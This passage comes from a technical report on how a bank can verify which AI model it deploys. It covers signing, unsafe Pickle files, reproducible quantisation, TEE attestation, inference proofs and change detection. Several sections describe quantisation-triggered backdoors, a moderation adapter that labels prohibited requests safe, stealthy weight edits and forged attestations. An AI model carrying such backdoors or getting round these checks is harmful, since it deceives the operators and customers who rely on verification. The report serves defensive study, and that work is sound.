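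Similarly, if any engineer can trigger the automated pipeline that publishes models, any engineer can obtain a valid company signature. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, warns that identity-based signing is no substitute for limiting who can start a publishing workflow.

The bank has to accept whichever signing method a model's publisher chose. For its own approvals, the simplest choice is probably a key kept inside a hardware device, with access limited to a few people who don't deploy models. The key is hard to copy, though an intruder who reaches the device may still be able to sign with it. A bank with many automated pipelines may prefer identity-based keys. The model-signing tool supports private Sigstore installations, which keep the bank's signing records out of the public log but require the bank to run and monitor its own.

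### File formats that can run code

Some checks have to happen before loading because opening certain model files can run code. The best-known example is Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, which many PyTorch models use. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can import and call ordinary Python functions. A malicious file can therefore run commands while it is being loaded, with the same permissions as the program loading it.

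*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers of these models included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a ban on Pickle would exclude some reputable models. Older models add to the exposure. A study cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026) found that monthly downloads of Pickle repositories rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

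Formats such as Safetensors store only the numbers and a header listing where each block begins, so the file can be opened without running any instructions from it. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), many leading open models now use Safetensors by default. PyTorch's weights-only mode offers similar protection for Pickle files by allowing only numerical arrays and basic data types. The team then has to separately supply the code that defines the model's structure.

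| Format | Can loading it run code? |
|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes, by design |
| Pickle in PyTorch's weights-only mode | The mode is designed to block it |
| Safetensors | The format holds no code |
| GGUF, common for quantised models | The weights hold no code, but the file can carry a chat template, which the engine runs on every request |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes, through the stored computation graph |
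| Keras archive in "safe mode" | The mode is designed to block it, but researchers have found ways around it |

A weights-only format makes the weights file much safer to open, but a repository can also contain Python code that the loader runs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that few users have adopted the settings that restrict such code, because of compatibility problems. The bank should leave remote code disabled in the loader, and review and sign any custom code that a model needs.

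Software that reads a harmless format can still have flaws. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in loading features that their developers promoted as secure. Each allowed an attacker to run code, and some affected Keras's safe mode. The bank should therefore first load any new model, whatever its format, on an isolated machine without customer data or passwords.

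Scanners search Pickle files for dangerous instructions without loading them. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Their own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in their test collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. They built both the scanner and the collection, so DITTO may do less well against attacks they did not think of. The bank will usually find it easier to ask the publisher for a Safetensors version than to investigate a scanner's warnings.

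### What a valid signature establishes

A successful check shows that the files are identical to the ones listed in the manifest, and that somebody who controlled the expected key or account signed that manifest. With Sigstore, it also shows roughly when they signed it.

For everything else, including whether the model is well trained and free of backdoors, the bank has to trust the signer. A publisher can include a test score in the signed record, but the signature shows only that the publisher stated the score. Tampering can also happen before signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs each model just before publishing it, and CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and signing. An additional signature as soon as training ends would leave less time for such tampering.

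The check also doesn't show which copy of the model is answering customers. The engine may be reading a different folder from the one that was verified, or a server that has run since February may still hold an older model in memory. Identifying the copy in use requires evidence from the running machine.

If a provider hosts an open-weight model for the bank, the bank can ask whether the provider checks signatures when loading the model and whether a failed check stops the server.

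### Who signs models today

Most of the evidence on adoption of model signing comes from publishers' own statements. IBM signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint on Hugging Face, although it still describes signing in its instructions as an experimental feature that may change.

NVIDIA began signing models in March 2025, but its statements differ on how many are signed. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* says that it signs all models in its NGC catalogue, while its announcement refers to all NVIDIA-published models. An NVIDIA security paper says that signing has started, with complete coverage as an eventual goal. A buyer can check for the "Signed" badge on the exact version it wants. NVIDIA has also begun to use the format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that extend what an AI agent can do.

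Hubs could make signing much more common by doing it for their users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's hub, Kaggle, that automatically signed each model with the uploader's identity during upload. In early 2024, Hugging Face let users sign changes to a repository but had no policy on signing, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reported that many repositories still offered limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin.

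The bank should therefore expect some models to be unsigned. It can download a fixed revision from the publisher's official account, compare the hashes with any that the publisher lists elsewhere, and sign the files itself after testing. Its signature will reveal later changes, but the bank should record in the baseline that there was no publisher's signature to verify.

### How the check fails in practice

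Many companies copy models from public hubs to an internal mirror so that their servers don't depend on an outside site. If the copying job doesn't verify signatures, a bad file can enter the mirror and reach every team that trusts it. The job should verify each model before storing it and keep the signature file with the model so that later users can repeat the check.

Checksums stored next to the files catch damaged downloads but, like an unsigned baseline, offer little protection against an intruder. NVIDIA's packaged inference software, NIM, automatically checks its downloads against checksums but leaves signature verification to the customer. The documented procedure verifies a separately downloaded copy of the model, so the customer still has to compare its hashes with those of the copy that NIM loads, or make NIM load the verified folder.

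Another common mistake is to log a failed check and start the server anyway. Teams often begin this way to avoid outages and never change the setting. According to NVIDIA's instructions, the verification command returns an error code on failure, but this helps only if the start-up script stops when it receives one. The script should also stop when the signature is missing, because otherwise an intruder could avoid the check by deleting the signature file. The team can test this by changing one character of a template on a test server and confirming that the server does not start.

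Adapters can also bypass a properly done check, because some engines can load them while running, hours after the software verified the base model. The bank's baseline lists no adapters, so its engine should have this feature switched off. A team that needs to swap adapters should sign each approved combination of adapter and base model, and have the engine verify the signature before the adapter takes effect.

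## Checking a model that was converted after it was signed

A publisher's signature on full-precision weights doesn't cover a quantised file that somebody else made from them. The person who converted the model can sign the new file so the bank can check who made it, but that signature doesn't show that the file came from the publisher's weights. A dishonest converter could alter some weights during the conversion, and the signature on the result would still be valid.

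The bank can find out by repeating the conversion and checking that it gets exactly the same file. Software developers do this with "reproducible builds", in which independent people compile a program from its source code and compare the result with the published version. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux operating system, pass this test, and examines how many quantised models would pass it.

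### What popular files record

Liu and Tsai studied files in GGUF, the format used by the open-source program llama.cpp. To make a typical 4-bit file, llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks. For each block, it searches for a scale, a multiplier that lets it approximate each weight as closely as possible using one of 16 whole numbers, and stores the scale and the chosen numbers. The search can also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text, to give priority to the weights that matter most.

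In August 2026, researchers examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no weights file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For one file from each, the researchers checked whether an outsider could obtain the source weights and any importance matrix, and whether the publisher had recorded the conversion software's version and the environment in which it ran. Judging by what publishers had recorded, the independent verifiability rate, which is the share of files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit, was 0 out of 198.

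| What the outsider needs | Repositories that provide it |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any importance matrix, counting weights in the linked base model's repository | 148 of 198 |
| The same, counting only weights in the repository itself | 111 of 198 |
| Release of llama.cpp, stated on the model card | 19 of 198 |
| Compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings | 0 of 198 |

The GGUF format has no standard field for the software environment, so even a careful publisher would have failed this part of the check unless they had described that environment on the model card.

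A rate of zero means that no publisher recorded enough settings to rebuild a file. An outsider can still rebuild some of the files by guessing the missing settings until the hashes match. Liu and Tsai showed that this works for at least three of the 198 files, and they did not try it on most of the others.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai ran a trial on four repositories of Qwen models from one publisher, who discloses more than most. Each repository had a 4-bit file, an 8-bit file, the full-precision source and the importance matrix. They tried to rebuild all eight 4-bit and 8-bit files on an x86 computer, the type found in most servers, and on an ARM computer.

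| Information used | Rebuilt exactly on x86 | Rebuilt exactly on ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, published source and importance matrix | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The above and the full recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The above, with floating-point contraction off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe lists the number format of each tensor, one of the separate tables of numbers that make up the weights. The publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than in the standard recipe suggested by a label such as "Q4_K_M". This wasn't in the model card, but the header of each converted file lists the formats. The same was true of a 3-billion-parameter IBM Granite model from the same publisher, whose 4-bit file matched in 263 of 363 tensors without the recipe and in all 363 with it.

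Floating-point contraction is a compiler setting that lets a processor multiply and add in one step, rounding once instead of twice. The small difference in rounding can change which scale the search picks, and therefore the stored weights. Contraction was off by default in the x86 build, so the recipe alone was enough there, but it was on in the ARM build.

In a separate experiment, x86 and ARM computers with default settings produced different files from the same source in three of four formats. With contraction off, the files matched in all four. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 0.06% higher with contraction off, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

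The remaining failures show why the bank should record the processor and software version too. On ARM, two 8-bit files each had one tensor whose stored bytes differed but represented the same numbers. The 4-bit file that failed on both computers came from an older release, which tailored its conversion code to the processor of the machine that built it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations and never matched more than 170 of the file's 339 tensors.

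They also tried to recreate one importance matrix from the same sample text and software release. None of the 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but using the recreated matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The bank therefore needs the original matrix, not just the sample text.

The trial is small, and nearly all of it concerns one publisher and one family of models. It covers only llama.cpp, which converts models on CPUs. Methods that use GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not give repeatable results.

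### A procedure for conversion

The bank should start from the publisher's full-precision release and verify its signature. To make an exact rebuild possible, it then needs to expand the baseline's conversion entry to cover everything that can affect the converted file:

| Input | What to record |
|---|---|
| Source | Revision and hashes of the signed files, and the hash of the 16-bit GGUF file made from them |
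| Recipe | Number format of every tensor, and the full command |
| Calibration data | The importance matrix itself, with its hash |
| Software build | Release, compiler and version, processor type, and contraction setting |
| Other files | Hashes of the tokenizer, chat template and configuration |

The bank's platform team can run the conversion itself with contraction turned off. Someone else should then repeat it from the same record on another machine, preferably one the first person cannot access. If the hashes match, the bank signs the converted file and adds the record to its baseline.

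If the bank wants to use a file that a third party converted, it can ask the third party to sign this list of inputs together with the hash of the result. Anyone, including the bank, can then rebuild the file and compare its hash with the signed one. Independent rebuilders could publish their results in a public log so that each user wouldn't have to repeat the work.

Two untampered conversions can have different whole-file hashes even if all their weights match, because llama.cpp writes the local path of the importance matrix into the converted file. The team should compare a hash for each tensor and then compare the remaining contents, ignoring only the importance matrix path. Comparing only the tensors could miss a changed chat template, which GGUF stores in the same file. The team should also compare the template and tokenizer with the signed originals, because a rebuild that copies them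 from the third party's file will reproduce any tampering.

If the converter didn't record the software environment, a mismatch between a rebuilt file and the published one doesn't prove tampering. Liu and Tsai rebuilt one small model and got three different untampered versions, none of which matched the published file. Often the simplest response is to discard the third party's file and convert the signed model in-house.

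Some publishers convert their models themselves. IBM's *gguf* project converts Granite models with an automated public process that uses fixed software versions for each model. For Granite 4.2 language models, it uses llama.cpp release b9850 and Transformers library version 5.8.0. The process also checks that each converted model starts and responds. IBM lists its compiler flags for manual builds but omits the contraction setting, so someone rebuilding a file might have to try both values.

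### Checking only part of a file

A team might save time by rebuilding only a random sample of blocks. Suppose somebody altered 0.1% of the blocks at random. Each sampled block has a 99.9% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all *n* sampled blocks are unaltered is about 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000. Checking 3,000 random blocks therefore gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block, whatever the size of the model.

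The required sample grows as the number of altered blocks falls. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights, so 0.1% of them is 27,000. If somebody altered only 100 blocks, the team would need to check about 810,000 blocks. If they altered only one, it would need to check 95% of the file.

Someone who chooses where to edit a model may need very few edits. Liu and Tsai made small changes to a single row of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same method worked on another prompt but failed on a third. That row occupies six of the model's roughly six million blocks, so a random sample of 3,000 blocks has about a 0.3% chance of including any of them.

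Accepting small differences between the two files doesn't solve the problem either. In the same model, a legitimate rebuild with the other contraction setting changed 0.22% of the weights, usually by very little. Random changes to the stored whole numbers were typically about 20 times larger, and a threshold on the size of the change caught them once they affected at least 0.2% of the weights. But every change to the embedding row stayed below that threshold, although an exact comparison of hashes would have caught the edit.

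Sampling also saves less work than it seems to, because the team still has to download and verify the source weights, which are about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. After doing that, it might as well rebuild the whole file.

### When the source model is harmful

A perfect match shows that the conversion was faithful, but it does not rule out a source model designed to misbehave after quantisation, because the bank could rebuild such a model exactly and every hash would match. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, first demonstrated such an attack for GGUF, with models that looked harmless at full precision but misbehaved in nine quantised formats. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), translation models did not confuse friend and foe at 16-bit precision but swapped them in up to 85.02% of cases after quantisation.

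The attack may not be easy to carry out. Liu and Tsai briefly tried the published code from *Mind the Gap* on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and didn't get a working attack. Researchers are also trying to repair affected models. *ReQOR* (2026) uses the well-behaved full-precision version as a guide for correcting the quantised one, without a separate clean copy.

For now, the bank should run its approval tests on the exact quantised file it plans to deploy. Test results for the full-precision model are useful for comparison but can't replace these tests. A harmful importance matrix causes a similar problem, because a rebuild with the same matrix reproduces its effects.

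### Merged models and adapters

Some developers make a new model by combining the weights of several existing ones. Signatures on the original models don't cover the combination, so the bank again needs a way to repeat the process. Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a popular merging tool, uses a configuration file that lists the source models, the merging method and its parameters. The file can also set the number format, tokenizer and chat template. The bank should save this file along with the tool's version and the exact revision and hashes of every source model.

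The chat template and the random seed are easy to overlook. The tool can choose the template automatically, by taking the most common one among the source models. The DARE methods discard some changes at random, so a rebuild also needs the seed, the number that determines those choices. An example configuration from Merge Crew, a group on Hugging Face, includes a seed. Liu and Tsai did not test merged models, so the bank should try a rebuild before it relies on rebuilding them.

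If the bank can't repeat a merge, it can at least check which models went into it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares small samples of a model's weights with those of known models. For one merge of three models, the tool estimated each model's share to within 0.011 of the published value. It also matched a 4-bit file to its source after reading only 149 megabytes of 4.4 gigabytes. However, at 4 bits it cannot reliably distinguish a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one, so a match would be poor evidence that nobody had altered the model.

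An adapter's files contain only the extra weights (6.3 megabytes in an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*), so checking their signature doesn't verify the base model or how it was quantised.

An adapter can pass tests with a full-precision base model but make harmful decisions once the base is quantised. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters built to do this, including one for content moderation that labelled prohibited requests as safe. The paper proposes testing the adapter with both versions of the base model and looking for errors that appear only after quantisation. The bank would need to run this test with its own quantisation settings and repeat it whenever those settings change.

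If the team permanently merges the adapter into the base model, it should record whether the merge came before or after quantisation, since the order can affect the weights. It can then rebuild the merged file and compare it as it would for any other conversion.

### Choosing an option

| Option | Effort | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a third party's signed file | Low | Shows who made the file, but not that the conversion was faithful |
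| Compare sampled weights with the source | Low | Suggests which model the file came from, but can miss small edits |
| Use the publisher's own signed conversion | Low | Avoids trusting another party, but the bank still relies on the publisher's process |
| Rebuild a third party's file | Moderate with a full record, high without one | An exact match shows a faithful conversion; a mismatch may be harmless |
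| Convert in-house | Moderate | The bank controls the process, but a compromised machine could alter the result |
| Convert in-house and repeat on a separate machine | Slightly higher | An exact match also makes tampering on one machine easy to detect |

The bank in the example already converts its own model, so repeating the conversion on a separate machine is probably worth the small extra effort. A smaller organisation may reasonably prefer to use the publisher's signed conversion. If the conversion doesn't give repeatable results, an alternative to an exact rebuild is a hardware-signed record of which program converted the model and which inputs it used.

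## Obtaining proof of what is running on the server

A bank can use remote attestation to find out which copy of a model is answering its customers. The server's hardware signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, and a customer checks that statement remotely.

### How a client checks a server

Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains that even the operating system's kernel cannot read a TEE's memory, and that debugging tools do not work inside it. Large language models usually run on GPUs, which are separate devices, so the protection has to extend to them. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode for this and can sign reports about themselves.

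Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents a complete check for Model Vault Encrypted, a hosting service that the company sells, so it is a vendor's account of its own design. On servers with AMD processors, the check works roughly like this:

1. As the server starts, the hardware hashes the firmware, the kernel, the inference software and its configuration. These hashes are the measurements.
2. Software inside the TEE generates an encryption key pair. The private key never leaves the TEE.
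3. The client sends a nonce, a random value that it uses only once.
4. The processor returns a signed report with the measurements, the public key and proof that it received the nonce. The key behind the signature is built into the chip. The GPU signs a report of its own.
5. The client follows the chain of certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's root certificate.
6. It confirms that the report answers its own nonce. Without this step, a provider could replay an old report from a server that used to run the approved software.
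7. It compares the measurements with the expected values, and checks that debugging is off and that the GPU is in confidential mode.
8. It encrypts its request with the public key from the report. Only the server that produced the report can decrypt the request, so the provider cannot pass the check with one machine and answer from another.

A measurement is only a hash, so it is useful to the bank only if the bank knows which software produces it. Cohere publishes signed lists of the expected values, and source code in a form that outsiders can rebuild to get the same measurements. If nobody outside the company has rebuilt it, the bank is only comparing Cohere's server with Cohere's own list.

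It also matters who checks the evidence. With AMD processors, a program on the customer's side examines the processor's report and sends the GPU's report to an NVIDIA service. With Intel processors, an Intel service examines the evidence and issues a signed pass that is valid for a few minutes, so the bank relies on Intel both to make the chip and to judge its report. Cohere also shows a verification badge in its web application, but the bank should log the results from the program on its side, since the badge comes from the company the bank is checking.

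### Getting the weights into the measurement

A genuine TEE running the approved software can still load the wrong weights, because the hardware takes its measurements at start-up, before the inference engine reads the weights from disk. Cohere lists the firmware, kernel, inference workload, container policy and GPU driver as measured items, but not the weights. A customer should therefore ask whether any of these items specifies the hash that the weights must have.

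Tinfoil (2026), another vendor of confidential hosting, has published a design that does fix it. The company puts the model's weights and configuration on a read-only disk image and divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks. It hashes every block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single 32-byte root hash remains. Changing any bit in the image changes the root hash.

The server's kernel receives the root hash as a start-up option. Because the hardware measures the start-up options, the root hash becomes part of the signed report before the server has read any weights. Whenever the engine reads a block, a Linux feature called dm-verity recomputes the hashes from that block up to the root. If they don't match, the engine gets an error instead of the data.

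When a signature is checked before loading, someone who controls the host machine could still change the disk after the check. dm-verity would catch the change when the engine read the altered block.

For an open-weight model, the bank can download the same revision, run Tinfoil's open-source tool on it and compare the resulting root hash with the one in the report. It should do this in March and add the root hash to the baseline, because it covers a whole disk image and won't match any of the file hashes already there. For a private model that the bank cannot download, comparing the root hashes from March and June still shows whether the weights on the server have changed.

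According to Tinfoil, the hashes add about 0.8% to the size of the image. Preparing the 554-gigabyte model Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but this is needed only once per version. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with dm-verity than without it. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed, but dm-verity no longer checks them.

### From a test result to a single answer

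The bank also wants to know that the model on the server is the one that passed its tests. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a protocol that connects a test score to a model's hash, and the hash to individual answers:

1. **Conversion (optional).** The model's owner sends encrypted weights to a TEE. The TEE quantises them, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that one came from the other. This is the hardware-signed alternative to rebuilding a converted file.
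2. **Test.** The owner sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code. Neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. **Use.** A TEE loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the published statements. It then returns each answer with a signed statement that links the model, the score, the prompt and the answer.

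With this protocol, the bank could test a vendor's closed model on its 500 banking questions without showing the vendor the questions, which would make it hard for the vendor to tune a model to them.

The protocol also lets an owner test the quantised version and serve the full one, on the grounds that the quantised version approximates the full one. The bank should insist on a test of the exact version that answers its customers.

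Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without GPU support, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The CPU runs used 4-bit weights and the GPU run used 16-bit weights.

| | CPU with TEE | Same number of CPU cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
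| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The TEE version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU version, mostly because it ran on a CPU. Using a TEE made the CPU version about 2.2 times as expensive, because the TEE needed a larger machine. The prototype shows that the protocol works, but its costs are little help in estimating the cost of a TEE that includes a GPU.

### Receipts for individual answers

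If a customer disputes an answer months later, the bank may want to prove which model gave it. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format for such evidence. After each answer, software inside the TEE signs a short record containing the model's name, version and hash; the hashes of the request and the answer; the time; the server's measurements; and the hash of its attestation report. The bank can include a nonce in its request to make sure the receipt is not an old one being reused.

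The draft lists several things a receipt doesn't prove. The software in the TEE fills in the model hash, so the bank has to examine that software to know whether it hashed the weights it loaded. The request and answer hashes don't show that the model produced the answer. The attestation report is usually generated when the server starts, not when it answers a request. The receipt also covers only the CPU side, so it doesn't show that the GPU was in confidential mode.

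The proposal is an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It has no formal status as a standard and expires on 6 January 2027. A bank negotiating a hosting contract today could ask for the same fields without requiring this format.

A server can also produce a new attestation for every answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* for an AI agent with a guardrail, a program that screens its answers. Generating each attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Running inside the TEE made the agent and its guardrails 25 to 38% slower. The check caught every simulated attack, including 10 changes to the guardrail's code and 100 altered answers.

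In this experiment the agent got its text from GPT-5.1 through an ordinary API, so the attestation covered the guardrail and the code that called the API, but not the model. A reseller could put a closed model's API behind a TEE in the same way and truthfully advertise "attested" answers, so the bank should ask whether the weights are inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues also warn against treating proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. One guardrail they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content.

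### What the protection costs on current GPUs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown from confidential computing on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. They ran each workload with and without the protection, changing nothing else.

| Workload | Loss of speed with protection |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, with patched and well-configured software | Under 1% |
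| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving with unsuitable software settings or workloads | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The large slowdowns come mainly from how the software sends commands to the GPU. Sending each command over an encrypted channel adds about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single batch, the step took only 1.04 times as long. A provider that quotes a 35% surcharge for confidential hosting may only need to change its settings to reduce the slowdown.

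Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, although they report that NVIDIA reached a similar conclusion. They did not measure how long start-up or attestation takes, or test whether the protection resists attack.

### Which providers offer attestation

The largest model APIs do not yet offer attestation, despite its low overhead. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a survey, examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock as it stood on 22 May 2026. None of them offered API customers an attestation of the machine that runs the model. Google and AWS rent out machines with TEEs but had not connected them to their model APIs. Ansari attributes the gap to the vendors' product decisions, since the technology is already in production. The bank should check for newer documentation before it signs a contract.

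Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' reasoning. These signatures let the provider recognise the reasoning when a customer sends it back in a later request, but they don't identify the weights that produced it.

For now, a bank that wants attestation can use a specialist such as Tinfoil, or a service such as Cohere's after asking the provider about the weights. It can also rent a machine with a TEE and run an open-weight model itself, but then it has to build the server image, work out the expected measurements and update them after every patch.

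### What attestation can miss

A new nonce proves that an attestation report is new, but most of the measurements in it date from when the server started, so they would not show an adapter loaded later. The bank should check the measured configuration for features that allow changes after start-up, such as remote logins and automatic updates, and require the provider to switch them off.

Weights can also change in memory after loading, through hardware faults or deliberate attacks. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit errors, and rehashing the loaded weights at intervals can detect larger changes, but only after they have happened.

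The bank also has to trust the chip maker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the evidence is reliable only if the hardware measures correctly and nobody has stolen the secret signing key. Researchers with physical access to servers have forged attestations. The most prominent example is the attack that Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes on hardware with Intel, AMD and NVIDIA protections. Intel's response, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), says that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protections.

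Physical access matters because the provider that might substitute a model often owns the servers or rents them from a company that does. Attestation gives strong evidence that the model has not been substituted by an intruder over the network, or by a provider changing a setting to save money. The evidence is weaker if the provider is willing to open its machines and attach equipment to the memory. The bank can reduce this risk by choosing a host whose data centre is owned by someone with no stake in which model runs there.

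### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can instead prove mathematically that a particular set of weights produced an answer, so that checking the answer no longer requires trusting the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights. It then runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs one exact result and ordinary model arithmetic rounds differently on different machines. Finally, it expresses the whole computation as equations between polynomials.

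The checker tests these equations at random points instead of repeating the computation. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree *d* or less agree at no more than *d* points. If the checker picks a point at random from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, as in one recent system, a false equation has almost no chance of passing. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

Two systems from November 2026 illustrate the overhead of obtaining such proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype built by Anthropic and several partners. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for open-weight models and compares it with FlashProve.

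| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the main test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times per GPU | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
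| What a proof covers | By default, one token of the reply | The whole reply, including the random choice of tokens |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The overhead ratios aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a standard inference engine and Sable's is its own engine. Solberg puts the cost of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. That would be too much to pay for every question about a bank fee, but it could be reasonable for a disputed loan decision.

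Both systems prove what the whole-number version of the model did, and that version doesn't always agree with the original. In Solberg's main test, the two versions had the same top choice for the next token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the top choice of FlashProve's version at every position. A mismatch is therefore not evidence that the provider substituted another model. The bank would have to test and approve the whole-number version, and the provider would have to serve it.

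Neither system is ready for the bank's chatbot. FlashProve's code is an unmaintained research prototype, according to Ticong, and Mint's *What is FlashProve?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in products. FlashProve's developers don't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match, according to Help Net Security. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak those of a closed model.

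*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the whole-number version by proving answers produced by unmodified inference software. The main proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the argument that it keeps the weights secret is incomplete.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

If the weights are public, the bank can check some of the provider's answers by rerunning the requests itself. Suppose the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests, and the bank can recognise every answer from that model by rerunning the request. The chance that the bank's sample contains none of these answers shrinks with each answer checked, and falls below 5% after 59 random answers.

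Solberg's figures imply that running a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens costs about 0.13 to 0.16 cents. The bank could therefore recompute 59 such answers for less than 10 cents of GPU time, compared with about $3.80 to have the provider prove them. Most of the expense of recomputing is in setting up a server that reproduces the provider's settings closely enough.

Rounding can still make two honest runs differ. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies. One forces every machine to add numbers in the same order, so that honest results match exactly. The other lets each machine run normally and accepts differences up to a limit measured in advance for each operation, so a dishonest provider could still make some small changes undetected. Both need the provider's cooperation. Without it, the bank can compare only the text and any logprobs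 it receives, using the statistical tests for checking an API from outside.

A referee can settle a dispute between the bank and the provider without rerunning the whole model if both cooperate by saving a fingerprint of their results after every step. The referee compares the fingerprints at the halfway point to see which half contains the first disagreement, then repeats the process within that half. For a computation of a million steps, the referee can find the first disputed step in about 20 comparisons and reruns only that step.

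Allen and colleagues describe a faster method that adds only milliseconds to each answer. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the computation, and the checker follows a random path from the output back to the input, checking that the values along it fit the published weights. This can catch a provider that ran a different model, but researchers have not yet shown that it stops a provider from making up the intermediate values.

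Recomputing a closed model's outputs requires its weights, so only the developer or an auditor to whom the developer gives access can do it. If a bank uses the model only through an API and its provider offers neither attestation nor proofs, the bank can examine only the model's answers.

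## Detecting that a model behind an API has changed

A bank that can see only a model's answers can still test whether the endpoint behaves as it did in March. Researchers call this change detection. The bank doesn't need a copy of the model and can instead compare new answers with those it collected when it approved the system. The comparison is difficult because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

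### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, when the software doesn't pick tokens at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

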